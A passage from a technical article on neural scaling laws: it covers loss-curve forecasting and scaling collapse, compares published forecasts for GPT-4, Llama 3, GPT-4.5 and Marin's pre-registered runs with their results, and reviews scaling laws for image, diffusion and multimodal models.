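however long it trains. For each pattern that the model can learn, an update removes a fraction Q/n^q of the remaining distance to the right answer. The loss depends on the square of that distance, so after K updates the pattern still adds

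(P/n^p)·(1 − Q/n^q)^(2K).

After 100 updates, 13% of the original error remains if the fraction is 1%, and 98% remains if it is 0.01%. The error on common patterns therefore disappears early in training, while the error on rare ones takes much longer to disappear. A final term covers the random error in the updates and is inversely proportional to B. Li and Maddison also adjust the learning rate inside the formula to imitate the effect of normalisation layers.

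They fitted both formulas to small runs and tested them on larger ones. The errors below are average Huber losses in units of 10^(−5), and lower is better.

| Largest test run, compared with the largest fitted run | Chinchilla formula, fitted runs | Chinchilla formula, test runs | Noisy quadratic system, fitted runs | Noisy quadratic system, test runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 times the compute | 0.7 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
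| 64 times | 1.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 1,024 times | 0.8 | 9.0 | 2.8 | 2.5 |

The first row comes from a different dataset and type of model. The Chinchilla formula matches the fitted runs more closely than the noisy quadratic system every time, but predicts the test runs less well. When Li and Maddison gradually removed the largest fitted runs, the two formulas did about equally well up to a 20-fold gap in compute. The Chinchilla formula was much worse by 100-fold, while the noisy quadratic system held up until about 4,000-fold. The noisy quadratic system has up to eight adjustable constants, compared with five in the Chinchilla formula, but its similar errors on fitted and test runs suggest that the extra constants did not cause overfitting.

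A developer can also use it to choose a batch size when time or memory is limited, not just compute. In tests with such limits, its recommended configurations were close to the actual best ones.

However, the runs were small. The largest took 6 × 10^19 FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's compute, and the models had a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens. Fitting the noisy quadratic system also requires extra runs at different batch sizes, and its predictions change too much when the learning rate changes. It is a promising replacement for the Chinchilla formula on long extrapolations, but Li and Maddison have not tested it at the scale where developers would need it.

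### Forecasting the whole training curve

Developers can forecast the loss throughout a training run as well as at its end, which is useful because a large run can last for months. They can do this because well-tuned models of different sizes improve in a similar pattern. If a developer divides each model's loss by its final value and plots the result against the fraction of training completed, the curves nearly coincide. Researchers call this scaling collapse. Bergsma and colleagues found that it requires the models to have the same number of training tokens per parameter, use the same learning-rate schedule, and average their updates over the same fraction of the run.

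Suppose that, halfway through training, every model on the invented ladder has a loss 1.08 times its final loss. The large run should then have a loss of about 1.89 × 1.08 = 2.04 at its halfway point.

Bu and colleagues turned this into a formula. At a fraction x of the way through training,

L(x) = L₀ + Φ(x)·(L_final − L₀).

The ladder's scaling law gives L_final, the forecast final loss. Φ(x) is the shared shape of the curves and equals 1 at the end of training. The constant L₀ is a baseline chosen to make the curves line up as closely as possible. Bu and colleagues ignore the first few hundred updates, when the shape is less regular.

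As a result, the losses at any given fraction of training, such as the halfway point, follow their own power law with the same exponent as the final losses. The fit can therefore use measurements from the middle of each run. Li and colleagues had found that adding such measurements to an ordinary fit helped only sometimes, but Bu and colleagues' formula accounts for the stage of training each measurement comes from.

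They fitted the formula to training runs of models with 1.18 billion to 4.16 billion parameters and predicted the whole curve of a 7-billion-parameter run to within 0.5%. The average error was 0.16%, compared with 0.71% and 1.06% for two earlier ways of lining up the curves. The 7-billion-parameter run took only about three times as much compute as the largest run in the fit, so this was a short extrapolation. They also forecast a Microsoft model with 2.8 trillion parameters to within 0.68%, but that forecast used Microsoft's own law for the final loss and the first three measurements from the run.

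### Finding a fault

A forecast of the loss curve lets engineers check a training run while it is still going. Cerebras used one to find a fault in its 1.8-billion-parameter Celerity model. Bergsma and colleagues compared the model's curve with that of the 500-million-parameter model and saw it begin to drift at about 60% of training. The loss on its own showed a sudden rise only after 90%, so without the comparison engineers might have looked for a cause near that point, such as repeated text late in the data.

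The drift had started when Cerebras restarted the job on a different set of computers. Using trial runs with different batch sizes, Cerebras traced it to a numerical error in the code that calculated the loss. The error appeared only when the computers processed the text in pieces of certain sizes. Cerebras fixed the code and restarted from a point before the drift, and the new curve followed the reference closely.

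Bergsma and colleagues could not divide by the final loss of a run in progress, because it was not yet known. They instead divided by the value that best aligned the run's loss curve with the smallest model's curve between 25% and 50% of training. This value is also a forecast of the final loss, so trials can be stopped early, which reduces the compute needed for tuning. In tests, they stopped each trial after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model, and still picked a weight decay setting almost as good as the best.

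Comparing the curves can reveal poor settings as well as faulty code. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that badly scaled settings could visibly separate the curves even when they made the scaling law only slightly worse. Curves can line up for other kinds of model too. In *Abra* (2026), the curves of six image generators came together within the first 15% of training.

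A run can depart from the forecast even when nothing is broken. In the Celerity runs with 234 tokens per parameter, the larger models' training loss drifted below the reference curve late in training. Their loss on text they had not trained on stayed in line with the forecast, so the apparent improvement was limited to the training text.

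## How forecasts of large runs compared with the results

Loss forecasts matter most for runs that are too expensive to repeat, but developers have published few forecasts for such runs. To judge one, an outsider needs to know how much smaller the fitted runs were, whether the developer fixed the forecast before seeing the result, and how large the error was. GPT-3's loss stayed close to the 2020 curve, but developers have not published all three facts for most of the larger models since then.

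### GPT-4

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extrapolated the furthest. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted a power law with a floor to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any measurements from that run. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which was not in the training data.

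OpenAI could not afford to tune a model of GPT-4's size directly, so it needed training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve, which was evidence that OpenAI had found such methods.

OpenAI wrote that its scaling law predicted GPT-4's final loss with "high accuracy", but gave no figure for the error. Citing competition and safety, it also withheld the model's size, its training compute and the make-up of its data. The chart of the forecast shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Without the missing details, nobody outside the company can repeat the fit.

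The missing figure matters because small errors in loss correspond to large amounts of compute. Under the made-up formula from the first section, a model trained on 10^25 FLOP would need about 16% more compute to lower its loss by 0.2%, and more than twice the compute to lower it by 1%. A result that misses the forecast by 1% can still look close to the line on a chart.

The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, estimated that GPT-4's training took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, based on reports of the model's size and the number of chips used. If that is right, the largest training run used to make the forecast took at most 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a hundredth of what GPT-3 took.

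### Llama 3 405B

Meta published much more about its largest Llama 3 model, but its main forecast was of the best model size rather than the loss. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta trained models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP. It found the best model at each budget with the equal-compute method and fitted a power law to the number of training tokens:

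D = 0.29 × C^0.53.

Meta extrapolated this law 3,800-fold, to a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and calculated that the optimal model would have 402 billion parameters and be trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. It then trained a model with 405 billion parameters on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

The printed constants give only 10.5 trillion tokens. An exponent of about 0.538 gives the published figure, so Meta probably truncated the exponent to two decimal places. Anyone who reuses the printed formula at this scale will get a much lower recommended token count.

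Meta chose the size of its model to fit the forecast, so the close match between the recommended model and the trained one doesn't test the forecast. Testing it would have required training several more models with the same enormous budget. Czech and colleagues fitted the same small runs directly and arrived at a recommendation of far less text, and no large run has shown which recommendation was better. Meta had good reason not to worry, because its curves of loss against model size became flatter as budgets grew, which meant that a moderate error in size would raise the loss only slightly. Meta did test a forecast of benchmark performance, which turned out slightly too low.

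### GPT-4.5 and the dispute over fading gains

In 2024, press reports suggested that larger pretraining runs were bringing smaller gains than before, and that OpenAI had stopped and restarted the training of its next large model. OpenAI released that model, GPT-4.5, in February 2025. The company used each whole version number to mark a 100-fold increase in scale, so GPT-4.5 was meant to be a tenfold increase over GPT-4.

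On the day OpenAI released GPT-4.5, the journalist Kantrowitz asked the company's chief research officer, Mark Chen, whether returns from scaling were tailing off (*GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn't Dead*, 2025). Chen replied, "No, we are seeing the same returns." He said OpenAI had projected the model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection for the next order of magnitude. He did not give the predicted or measured loss.

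*GPT-4.5*, a web page of annotated quotations from a video that OpenAI released that spring, reports similar comments from members of the training team. They said that test loss was still predictable and that the company's own code was still their best text for measuring it. They preferred the code to public benchmarks because benchmark answers may already be in the training data of a model trained on most of the internet.

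Other remarks in the video make the result harder to interpret. Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes the team as saying that different parts of its work scaled in surprising ways, and that some changes made during the run helped more than expected. If the forecast assumed the original recipe, these changes could have hidden a shortfall. The team also found that a bug in a simple summation in PyTorch, the software library it used, had been causing several seemingly unrelated problems.

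The *GPT-4.5* page called GPT-4.5 "a nail in the coffin for scaling laws". The case against the model was mostly about value for money. Fortune (2025) reported that it cost 15 to 30 times as much to use as GPT-4o, an existing OpenAI model, and that OpenAI had deleted a line calling GPT-4.5 "not a frontier model" from its technical paper. Chen told Kantrowitz that people preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o about 60% of the time for everyday use, a modest lead at that price.

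tmychow tried to separate the effect of pretraining from everything else that had changed since GPT-4. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and their training methods were probably similar. tmychow fitted benchmark scores to their compute and extended the trend to GPT-4.5, which scored on the trend or above it. This is only indirect evidence about loss, since it compares finished products from two companies and depends on guesses about OpenAI's compute.

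GPT-4.5 disappointed, in tmychow's view, because other models had improved since GPT-4. Better training after pretraining had made much smaller models at least as good as GPT-4, and models trained to reason step by step were beating GPT-4.5 on some tests at a fiftieth of the price.

A scaling law can hold exactly even as the gains shrink, because each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before. Lang asked in *Leon Lang's Shortform* whether the lines were really bending or the bend was an artefact. The floor on the loss would be enough to produce such a bend.

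The evidence therefore favours OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.5 stayed near the curve, but the claim still rests on the company's word. It is also little help in forecasting later models. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reported the team as saying that data, rather than compute, had started to limit its best models, and a law fitted to runs with plenty of fresh text doesn't cover that case.

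### Forecasts that outsiders can check

The best-documented forecast comes from Marin, a project that publishes its models, training data recipe, code and logs. *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the model card for one of Marin's Delphi models, describes how the project fitted a scaling law to small runs and pre-registered a forecast for a large one, recording it before the result was known. The large run trained a model with 25 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. It used 10^23 FLOP, 300 times the compute behind the forecast, and its final loss was within 0.2% of the prediction.

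Marin also fixed the training recipe in advance. One set of rules determined the model size and training settings for each compute budget. The learning rate, for example, was inversely proportional to the number of training tokens raised to the power 0.3, so 100 times as many tokens would reduce it to about a quarter. The result therefore tests the whole procedure, and Marin had much less room to adjust the settings to match the forecast.

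Marin made a second public forecast for a model that has 129 billion parameters and uses 16 billion of them on each token. The computer scientist Percy Liang (2026) gave the predicted loss as 2.252 in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*. The finished model had a lower loss, which is a better result but still a forecasting error.

Bu and colleagues forecast the final loss of Microsoft's 2.8-trillion-parameter model to within 0.3%, over a 130-fold increase in compute. They made the forecast after the run ended and used measurements from that run, so it is weaker evidence than Marin's first forecast.

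In *Predict before you train* (2026), particle physicists ran a similar test on models trained on collision data instead of text. They fitted a law to 136 combinations of model size and compute budget, none above 3 × 10^18 FLOP, and then trained five larger models with up to 113 times as much compute. The forecasts were off by 0.26% on average and 0.66% at worst. Five results give a better estimate of typical accuracy than one does, but the largest of these runs used only about a three-hundredth as much compute as Marin's.

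Inaccurate forecasts are published less often. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) describes a neural network that corrects a Chinchilla-style formula to account for a run's settings. At the largest size tested, about a billion parameters, the formula predicted too high a loss, and the network's correction could increase the error. In *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a follow-up on predicting loss on mathematical text, forecasts for held-out runs got worse as the researchers removed the largest runs from the fit, and eventually the fit failed.

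### Why the record looks better than the method

A developer whose forecast fails has little reason to publish it and may not even finish the run. Cerebras restarted its drifting Celerity run, and Chen said OpenAI often stops its large runs to diagnose them. This is a sensible use of a forecast, but it means some finished runs match their forecasts because engineers corrected the runs until they did.

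Developers also have some freedom to decide what counts as success. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026) used small runs to choose the learning rate for a model with 155 billion parameters, trained with about 98 times the compute of those runs. The paper took the large run's smooth loss curve as confirmation. But a learning rate well below the best one could also produce a smooth curve, and checking that the curve is smooth does not compare predicted loss with measured loss.

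Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), some of them at the Chinese developer StepFun, wrote that findings from small experiments "often fail to transfer" to production systems. They were introducing a new scaling law, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of existing ones. So did Videau and colleagues, who reported an average error of 5.2% for an older formula. Papers that propose a new formula tend to show the old one at its worst, and developers' reports have the opposite tendency. A careful team should probably expect errors well below 5%, but not as low as Marin's 0.2% every time.

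Pre-registration removes part of this bias, because a failed forecast stays on the record. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register predictions of its models' abilities before large runs and hoped others would too. Of the language-model forecasts described here, only Marin's two were pre-registered.

### How far and how accurately

| Forecast | Compute, compared with the fitted runs | When the forecast was fixed | Error in final loss |
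|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | at least 10,000 times | shortly after training began | no figure |
| Marin, 25 billion parameters | 300 times | before the result, on public record | within 0.2% |
| Microsoft's model, by Bu and colleagues | 130 times | after training | within 0.3% |
| Five particle physics models | up to 113 times | before training | 0.26% on average, 0.66% at worst |

Published results support extrapolating the final loss by a factor of about 100 to 300, with an error of a few tenths of a percent when the small runs are well tuned and the training recipe stays the same. The GPT-4 results suggest that much longer extrapolations can work, but don't show how accurate they are.

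Statistics gives some reason to expect this. Lourie and colleagues worked out how errors in small runs spread into a forecast when the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes. If u is the logarithm of compute and each of n runs has a chance error of typical size σ in the logarithm of its loss, the error in a forecast at u\* is typically

σ·√(1/n + (u\* − ū)²/Σ(u_j − ū)²),

where ū is the average of u over the runs and the sum covers all of them. For four runs spaced a factor of ten apart, this is 1.2σ for a forecast ten times beyond the largest run, 1.6σ at 100 times, 2.1σ at 1,000 times and 2.5σ at 10,000 times. The error grows with the number of tenfold steps and not with the compute itself, so a forecast can go a long way before chance errors ruin it.

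Those figures are too optimistic for real forecasts because they leave out the uncertainty about the floor. On the invented ladder, that uncertainty was enough to triple an error of 0.02 at 1,000 times the compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that a change in the data or the training method can shift the curve.

The pre-registered evidence also comes from fairly small models. Marin's 10^23 FLOP run used about a third of the compute that trained GPT-3 in 2020, and less than a three-hundredth of what trained Llama 3 405B. A developer who planned a 10^26 FLOP run and wanted to extrapolate by no larger a factor than Marin did would need a scaling ladder whose largest run used about as much compute as GPT-3.

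## Scaling laws for images, video and mixed data

A scaling law needs a sequence of tokens and a loss, which do not have to come from text. Once a program has converted pictures, sound or molecules into tokens, a model can learn to predict them, and its loss falls with scale along the same kind of curve. The curve's constants differ between kinds of data, and an image generator with a lower loss does not always make better pictures.

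### Turning pictures into tokens

A pixel is three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. The simplest image model treats every number as a token, reads the picture row by row from the top left, and predicts each number from the ones before it. Its vocabulary has 256 entries, so giving every entry equal probability produces a loss of ln 256, or about 5.5. A 32 × 32 picture becomes 3,072 tokens. A 512 × 512 picture would become 786,432, which is too many for most models.

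Developers therefore usually compress pictures first. In one common method, they train a separate network to turn a picture into a small grid of codes, each chosen from a fixed list of a few thousand, and to turn the codes back into an approximate picture. These codes serve as the tokens. For video, the network encodes one frame at a time.

A model's loss depends partly on how its data is represented as tokens. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models on the same web images represented in five ways. For each representation, they estimated the irreducible loss, which is the part of the loss that more scale cannot remove.

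| Form of the picture | Tokens per picture | Possible values of a token | Floor per token | Floor per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8, colour values | 192 | 256 | 3.13 | 602 |
| 16 × 16, colour values | 768 | 256 | 2.64 | 2,026 |
| 32 × 32, colour values | 3,072 | 256 | 2.21 | 6,806 |
| 64 × 64, coarse codes | 256 | 4,096 | 4.09 | 1,047 |
| 64 × 64, fine codes | 1,024 | 1,024 | 3.17 | 3,246 |

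For the same 64 × 64 pictures, the floor is 1,047 per picture with the coarse codes and 3,246 with the finer ones. The coarse codes give a higher loss per token, as longer text tokens do, but a lower loss per picture, because the model doesn't have to predict the extra detail that the compression removes. The losses of two image models are therefore comparable only if both models use the same tokens at the same resolution.

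### The same curve in every domain

Henighan and colleagues published their results nine months after the first language laws. They used about 100 million web pictures, 100 hours of video in 16-frame clips, pictures with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each domain they trained transformers to predict the next token, with sizes from about 10,000 parameters up to 3 billion in some cases. For language they reused OpenAI's earlier results, including GPT-3's. They fitted every domain with a power law plus a constant,

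L = E + (x₀/x)^α,

where x is either parameters or compute.

| Domain | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for compute | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language (no floor) | 0.070 | 0.048 | 0.73 |
| Pictures, 8 × 8 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Pictures, 16 × 16 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Pictures, 32 × 32 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Pictures, 64 × 64, coarse codes | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
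| Pictures, 64 × 64, fine codes | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Pictures from captions (loss on the picture) | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Video | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Mathematics, harder problems | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.69 |

The language exponents are not comparable with the others, because Henighan and colleagues could not find a floor for the loss on text, even with GPT-3's results. Increasing compute tenfold removes 35% of the reducible loss (the part above the floor) for 8 × 8 images and 21% for 32 × 32 images.

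The fits were close even where the reducible loss was a small part of the total. Only the smallest models did worse than the trend, on video and the larger pictures, perhaps because they had to handle thousands of positions with about 10,000 parameters. Henighan and colleagues also measured the loss on 1,000 individual test pictures with models of different sizes, and the loss on nearly every picture they examined followed a power law with a floor. The loss improved most on colourful scenes with people or crowds and least on black-and-white pictures and plain backgrounds.

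In every domain, the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7 (last column), a uniformity the researchers had not expected. The advice to put most extra compute into larger models therefore seemed to apply well beyond text.

This advice predates Chinchilla. The experiments also shared features of the first language study that were later found to distort estimates of the best split between model size and data. Every run used the same 3,000-update warm-up, the parameter counts excluded embeddings, and the researchers did not correct for batch size. Some of the agreement between domains may come from this shared method. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) applied the Chinchilla paper's equal-compute method to 32 × 32 images and got an exponent of 0.55 for model size, compared with 0.65 in 2020. They attributed the 2020 figure to the use of losses from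 the middle of long runs, though in experiments on text this had made little difference.

### Reading the floor as entropy

Henighan and colleagues also proposed a meaning for the two parts of the formula. If P is the true distribution of the data and Q is the model's predicted distribution, the average loss is

L = S(P) + D(P‖Q).

S(P) is the entropy of the data, which is the loss of a perfect predictor. D(P‖Q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from giving the wrong probabilities, and it is zero only when every probability is correct. In the earlier example, where "chocolate" and "tea" were equally likely to come next, the entropy is 0.693. A model that gives "chocolate" 0.8 and "tea" 0.2 has an average loss of (0.223 + 1.609)/2 = 0.916, so the divergence is 0.916 − 0.693 = 0.223.

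That equation is true by definition. The proposed interpretation equates the fitted floor with the entropy and the power-law term with the divergence. This holds only if a transformer with unlimited parameters, data and compute would match the data's true distribution exactly.

The fit for 8 × 8 pictures gives a model with a billion parameters a reducible loss of about 4 per picture, out of a total loss of about 600. Henighan and colleagues concluded that such models may be nearly perfect at this resolution. Their fits also give the scale needed to get equally close to the irreducible loss for larger pictures.

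| Resolution | Parameters for a reducible loss of 4 per picture | Compute for the same loss (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 0.8 billion | 10^20 |
| 16 × 16 | 7 trillion | 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 32 × 32 | 10^24 | 2 × 10^40 |

The two columns come from separate fits with rounded constants, so the last row is very rough. Even the middle row corresponds to about seven times the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B, though the images are only the size of a browser tab icon. For the last frame of a video clip, Henighan and colleagues forecast that coming within a few units of the floor would take about 10 trillion parameters and 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP. They did not expect practical uses to need a nearly perfect model.

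Estimating the floor from the amount of data instead of compute gave 599 instead of 602 for 8 × 8 pictures, and 2,013 instead of 2,023 for 16 × 16. This close agreement supports interpreting the floor as entropy. But for the 8 × 8 pictures, the difference of 3 is almost as large as the remaining loss of 4, so the fits don't locate the floor quite precisely enough to support the description "nearly perfect".

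The mathematics results conflict with the reading of the fitted floor as entropy alone. Each question has one right answer, so the entropy is zero, but the fitted floors were 0.14 and 0.28 on test problems that were harder than the training problems. A fitted floor can therefore include a lasting mismatch between training and test data, or an error in the fit, as well as entropy.

### What the last part of the loss contains

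Larger image models can be better classifiers even when they are barely better at predicting pixels. Henighan and colleagues took models trained to predict the pixels of 32 × 32 images, replaced each model's output layer with a classifier, and continued training on ImageNet photographs shrunk to the same size. The classification error kept falling along a power law as models grew well past 10 million parameters, where the pixel-prediction loss had begun to flatten near its floor. Models trained only to classify overfitted.

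This is possible because a picture's category carries little information compared with the loss that the model can still remove. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so naming the right one removes at most ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats of uncertainty. By the fitted law, a model with 10 million parameters still has a reducible loss of about 650 nats per picture. That is less than a tenth of its total loss, but it could include a great deal of information about what the picture shows.

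Henighan and colleagues tested whether larger models do better on mathematics problems harder than those they were trained on. A program generated questions in algebra, calculus, probability and other areas, with difficulty levels up to 10 for training and up to 19 for testing. Larger models did better on the harder questions, but only because they had learned the training problems better. A small model and a large one with the same training loss got about the same results.

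Henighan and colleagues used captioned pictures to measure how much one kind of data reveals about another. They compared a model's loss on a picture with its caption and with a blank caption. With about a billion parameters, the caption lowered the loss by about 8 per picture, which is roughly a tenth of the information in the caption. That share grew only with the logarithm of model size, and doubling it would take about 3 trillion parameters. For models that wrote captions from pictures, the loss was about 3.4 per word, so a 32 × 32 pixel picture provided about as much information about its caption as two or three words contain.

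### Better loss and better pictures

Later researchers cared more about the quality of generated pictures than about the loss. They usually measure quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network processes a set of real pictures and a set of generated ones, and the FID measures how much the two sets of results differ in their average and spread. A lower FID is better.

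*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (Tian, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) changed the order of prediction. Its model, VAR, first predicts one token for the whole picture, then a small grid of tokens, then finer and finer grids, a method called next-scale prediction. Tian and colleagues trained 12 sizes, from 18 million to 2 billion parameters, and found a correlation of about −0.998 between the logarithms of model size and loss, where −1 would be a perfectly straight downward line. As with the first language laws, though, a curve with a floor could look almost as straight, and their fitted formulas have no floor.

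Larger VAR models made better pictures, with FID falling from 3.30 at 310 million parameters to 1.92 at 2 billion. By the fitted law, the same increase in size reduced errors in predicting the finest grid of tokens by only about 3%, presumably because many different tokens would make an equally good picture. When Tian and colleagues kept only the better pictures from the largest model, its FID fell to 1.73. Real photographs from the validation set scored 1.78, so FID could measure almost no further improvement.

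With other designs, lower loss did not always mean better images. *Fluid* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared four kinds of image model with 150 million to 3 billion parameters. The models used either discrete tokens, each a choice from 8,192 codes, or continuous tokens, each a list of 16 numbers, and they predicted the tokens either row by row or in random order. Loss followed a power law in all four kinds.

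But the row-by-row models with discrete tokens stopped improving at about a billion parameters on FID and GenEval, which tests whether a picture has the objects, colours and positions specified in the prompt. Even with 3 billion parameters, models with discrete tokens could not draw an accurate *Mona Lisa*, because the tokenizer had already discarded too much detail. The loss doesn't reflect this missing detail because it measures only how well a model predicts its tokens.

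Random order with continuous tokens worked best, and Fan and colleagues called this design Fluid. Over a twentyfold range of model sizes, its loss had a correlation of 0.917 with FID and −0.931 with GenEval (where higher is better). When they trained a larger version with 10.5 billion parameters, FID improved from 6.41 to 6.16 but GenEval fell from 0.70 to 0.69, so the relationship between loss and quality did not hold for GenEval at that size.

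### Diffusion models

Many image and video generators use diffusion instead of predicting tokens one after another. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture and the model learns to predict how to remove it. The loss is the average squared error of these predictions, so it is not comparable with a cross-entropy loss. To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise and removes it in small steps.

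This loss has a floor too, since several clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) estimates the floor separately instead of fitting it as part of the curve. For models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the resulting law had an exponent of only 0.014, so ten times the compute removed about 3% of the reducible loss.

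Early evidence linked compute more closely to picture quality than to loss. In *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), FID followed a power law in compute, while loss fitted one less well. In *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, Peebles and Xie (2022) used a transformer in place of the network design then usual in diffusion models. FID fell consistently as the transformer did more arithmetic per picture, whether they enlarged the network or cut the picture into more tokens.

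*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) fitted a full law on budgets from 10^17 to 6 × 10^18 FLOP. It found that the trend in loss matched the trend in FID, even across datasets, and that model size should grow faster than data. *Abra*, a Luma AI study with budgets of up to 10^22 FLOP, found instead that parameters and data should grow at the same rate, with about 200 image tokens per parameter. This ratio varied by only about 17 in either direction across many ways of fitting the curve.

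The larger study also found a more complicated link between loss and quality. Every quality measure improved along a power law in compute, but the best split of compute between parameters and data differed by measure. Getting the best FID called for faster growth in data, while getting the best CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, called for faster growth in parameters. To compare model sizes fairly, the researchers also had to tune each model's guidance, a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the picture, separately for each measure.

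*Abra* advises developers to err towards too much data, because doubling the best ratio raised the loss by less than 0.5%. It describes language models as much more sensitive to the ratio, but that contrast is doubtful. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts that a language model with four times the best ratio has a loss only about 0.3% above the minimum. The percentages also refer to different kinds of loss, so they are a poor basis for comparison.

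There is less evidence for video. *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers* (2024) aimed to find the best model size and training settings before an expensive run, but *Abra* notes that the paper's laws are based on models with at most 250 million parameters.

### Back to raw pixels

Yan and colleagues returned to the oldest method, predicting one pixel after another, and used 300 million pictures. At a resolution of 32 × 32, the best ratio of training data to model size was over 400 pixels per parameter. They repeated the analysis with two other targets. One was the accuracy of a simple classifier that took the model's internal values as input and predicted ImageNet categories. The other was a Fréchet distance, similar to FID, for pictures whose lower half the model had filled in.

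| Target | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Recognition | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Completing pictures | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The split that minimised loss was therefore close to the best one for recognition, but not for generation. For a budget of 10^24 FLOP, Yan and colleagues projected that the best model for recognition would train on 4.1 billion images and the best one for generation on 16.4 billion. Higher-resolution images favoured larger models. At 64 × 64, the projected best model size for recognition grew as about C^0.66.

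Two short-range forecasts were very accurate. With five times the compute of the largest runs used for fitting, one model recognised 46.41% of test pictures, compared with a forecast of 46.39%, and another had a Fréchet distance of 240, compared with a forecast of 244. A long-range forecast of 85% accuracy at 10^24 FLOP deserves much less trust. It adds about 11 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute, so two more tenfold increases would take it past 100%. Existing methods also reach similar accuracy with about a two-thousandth of that compute.

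### Training on several kinds of data

Training one model on text, pictures and sound together helps if each kind of data teaches it something useful about the others, and hurts if they compete for the same parameters. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, ran more than 250 experiments to find out when each happens. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to seven kinds of data separately, with models of 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The last column below is β/(α + β), calculated from their exponents.

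| Data | α (parameters) | β (data) | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Molecules, written as text | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Speech with transcripts | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Speech | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Text | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Pictures | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Pictures with captions | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Doubling the number of parameters reduces the part of the loss caused by limited model size by 23% for code, but only 9% for images. The best split of compute between parameters and data depends on the ratio of their two exponents, which varies much less than the exponents themselves, so parameters and data should grow at roughly similar rates for all seven types of data.

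For a model trained on equal amounts of two kinds of data, i and j, Aghajanyan and colleagues started with the average of the two separate losses and added an interaction:

L = ½(L_i + L_j) − G + a/N^x + b/(D_i + D_j)^y.

G is the most that the two kinds of data can help each other, and the last two terms are the harm from competition between them, which shrinks with scale. If G is 0.10 and the competition terms add up to 0.15, the mixed model does worse than two separate models by 0.05. When greater scale reduces the sum of those terms to 0.06, the mixed model does better by 0.04.

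They fitted this to seven pairs. For speech and text, the law predicted a turning point at about 30 billion parameters and 45 billion tokens. A model they trained at that size did significantly better than separate models for speech and text, but this tested the forecast for only one pair. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the turning point follows from treating G as a constant. In this formula, competition shrinks with scale while the help, G, stays the same, so any pair with a positive G must eventually benefit.

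In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models on both pictures and text from the start, with text as the output. In early fusion, pieces of the picture go straight into the main transformer, while in late fusion a separate network processes the picture first. Many developers build late-fusion models by joining a language model to an already trained image network. When Shukor and colleagues trained both designs from scratch, early fusion did slightly better at small sizes and about the same at larger ones.

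With early fusion, the best model size grew with training compute C as C^0.53. Shukor and colleagues compared this exponent with the 0.46 printed in the Chinchilla paper, but the corrected figure of 0.51 is closer. Changing the mixture of captions, web documents and plain text moved the exponent between 0.52 and 0.58. Switching to models that use only some of their parameters on each token had a larger effect, lowering the exponent to 0.36, which means these models need relatively more data.

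Training data rarely contains equal amounts of text and pictures, and pictures may help a model with text more than text helps it with pictures. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) extends the two-way formula to unequal mixtures, with a separate constant for each direction and a penalty for repeated data. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* points out that several earlier studies added plain text to a set of captioned pictures, which changed both the share of matched pairs and the total amount of data, so their results can't separate the two effects.

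### Fitting a law for a new kind of data

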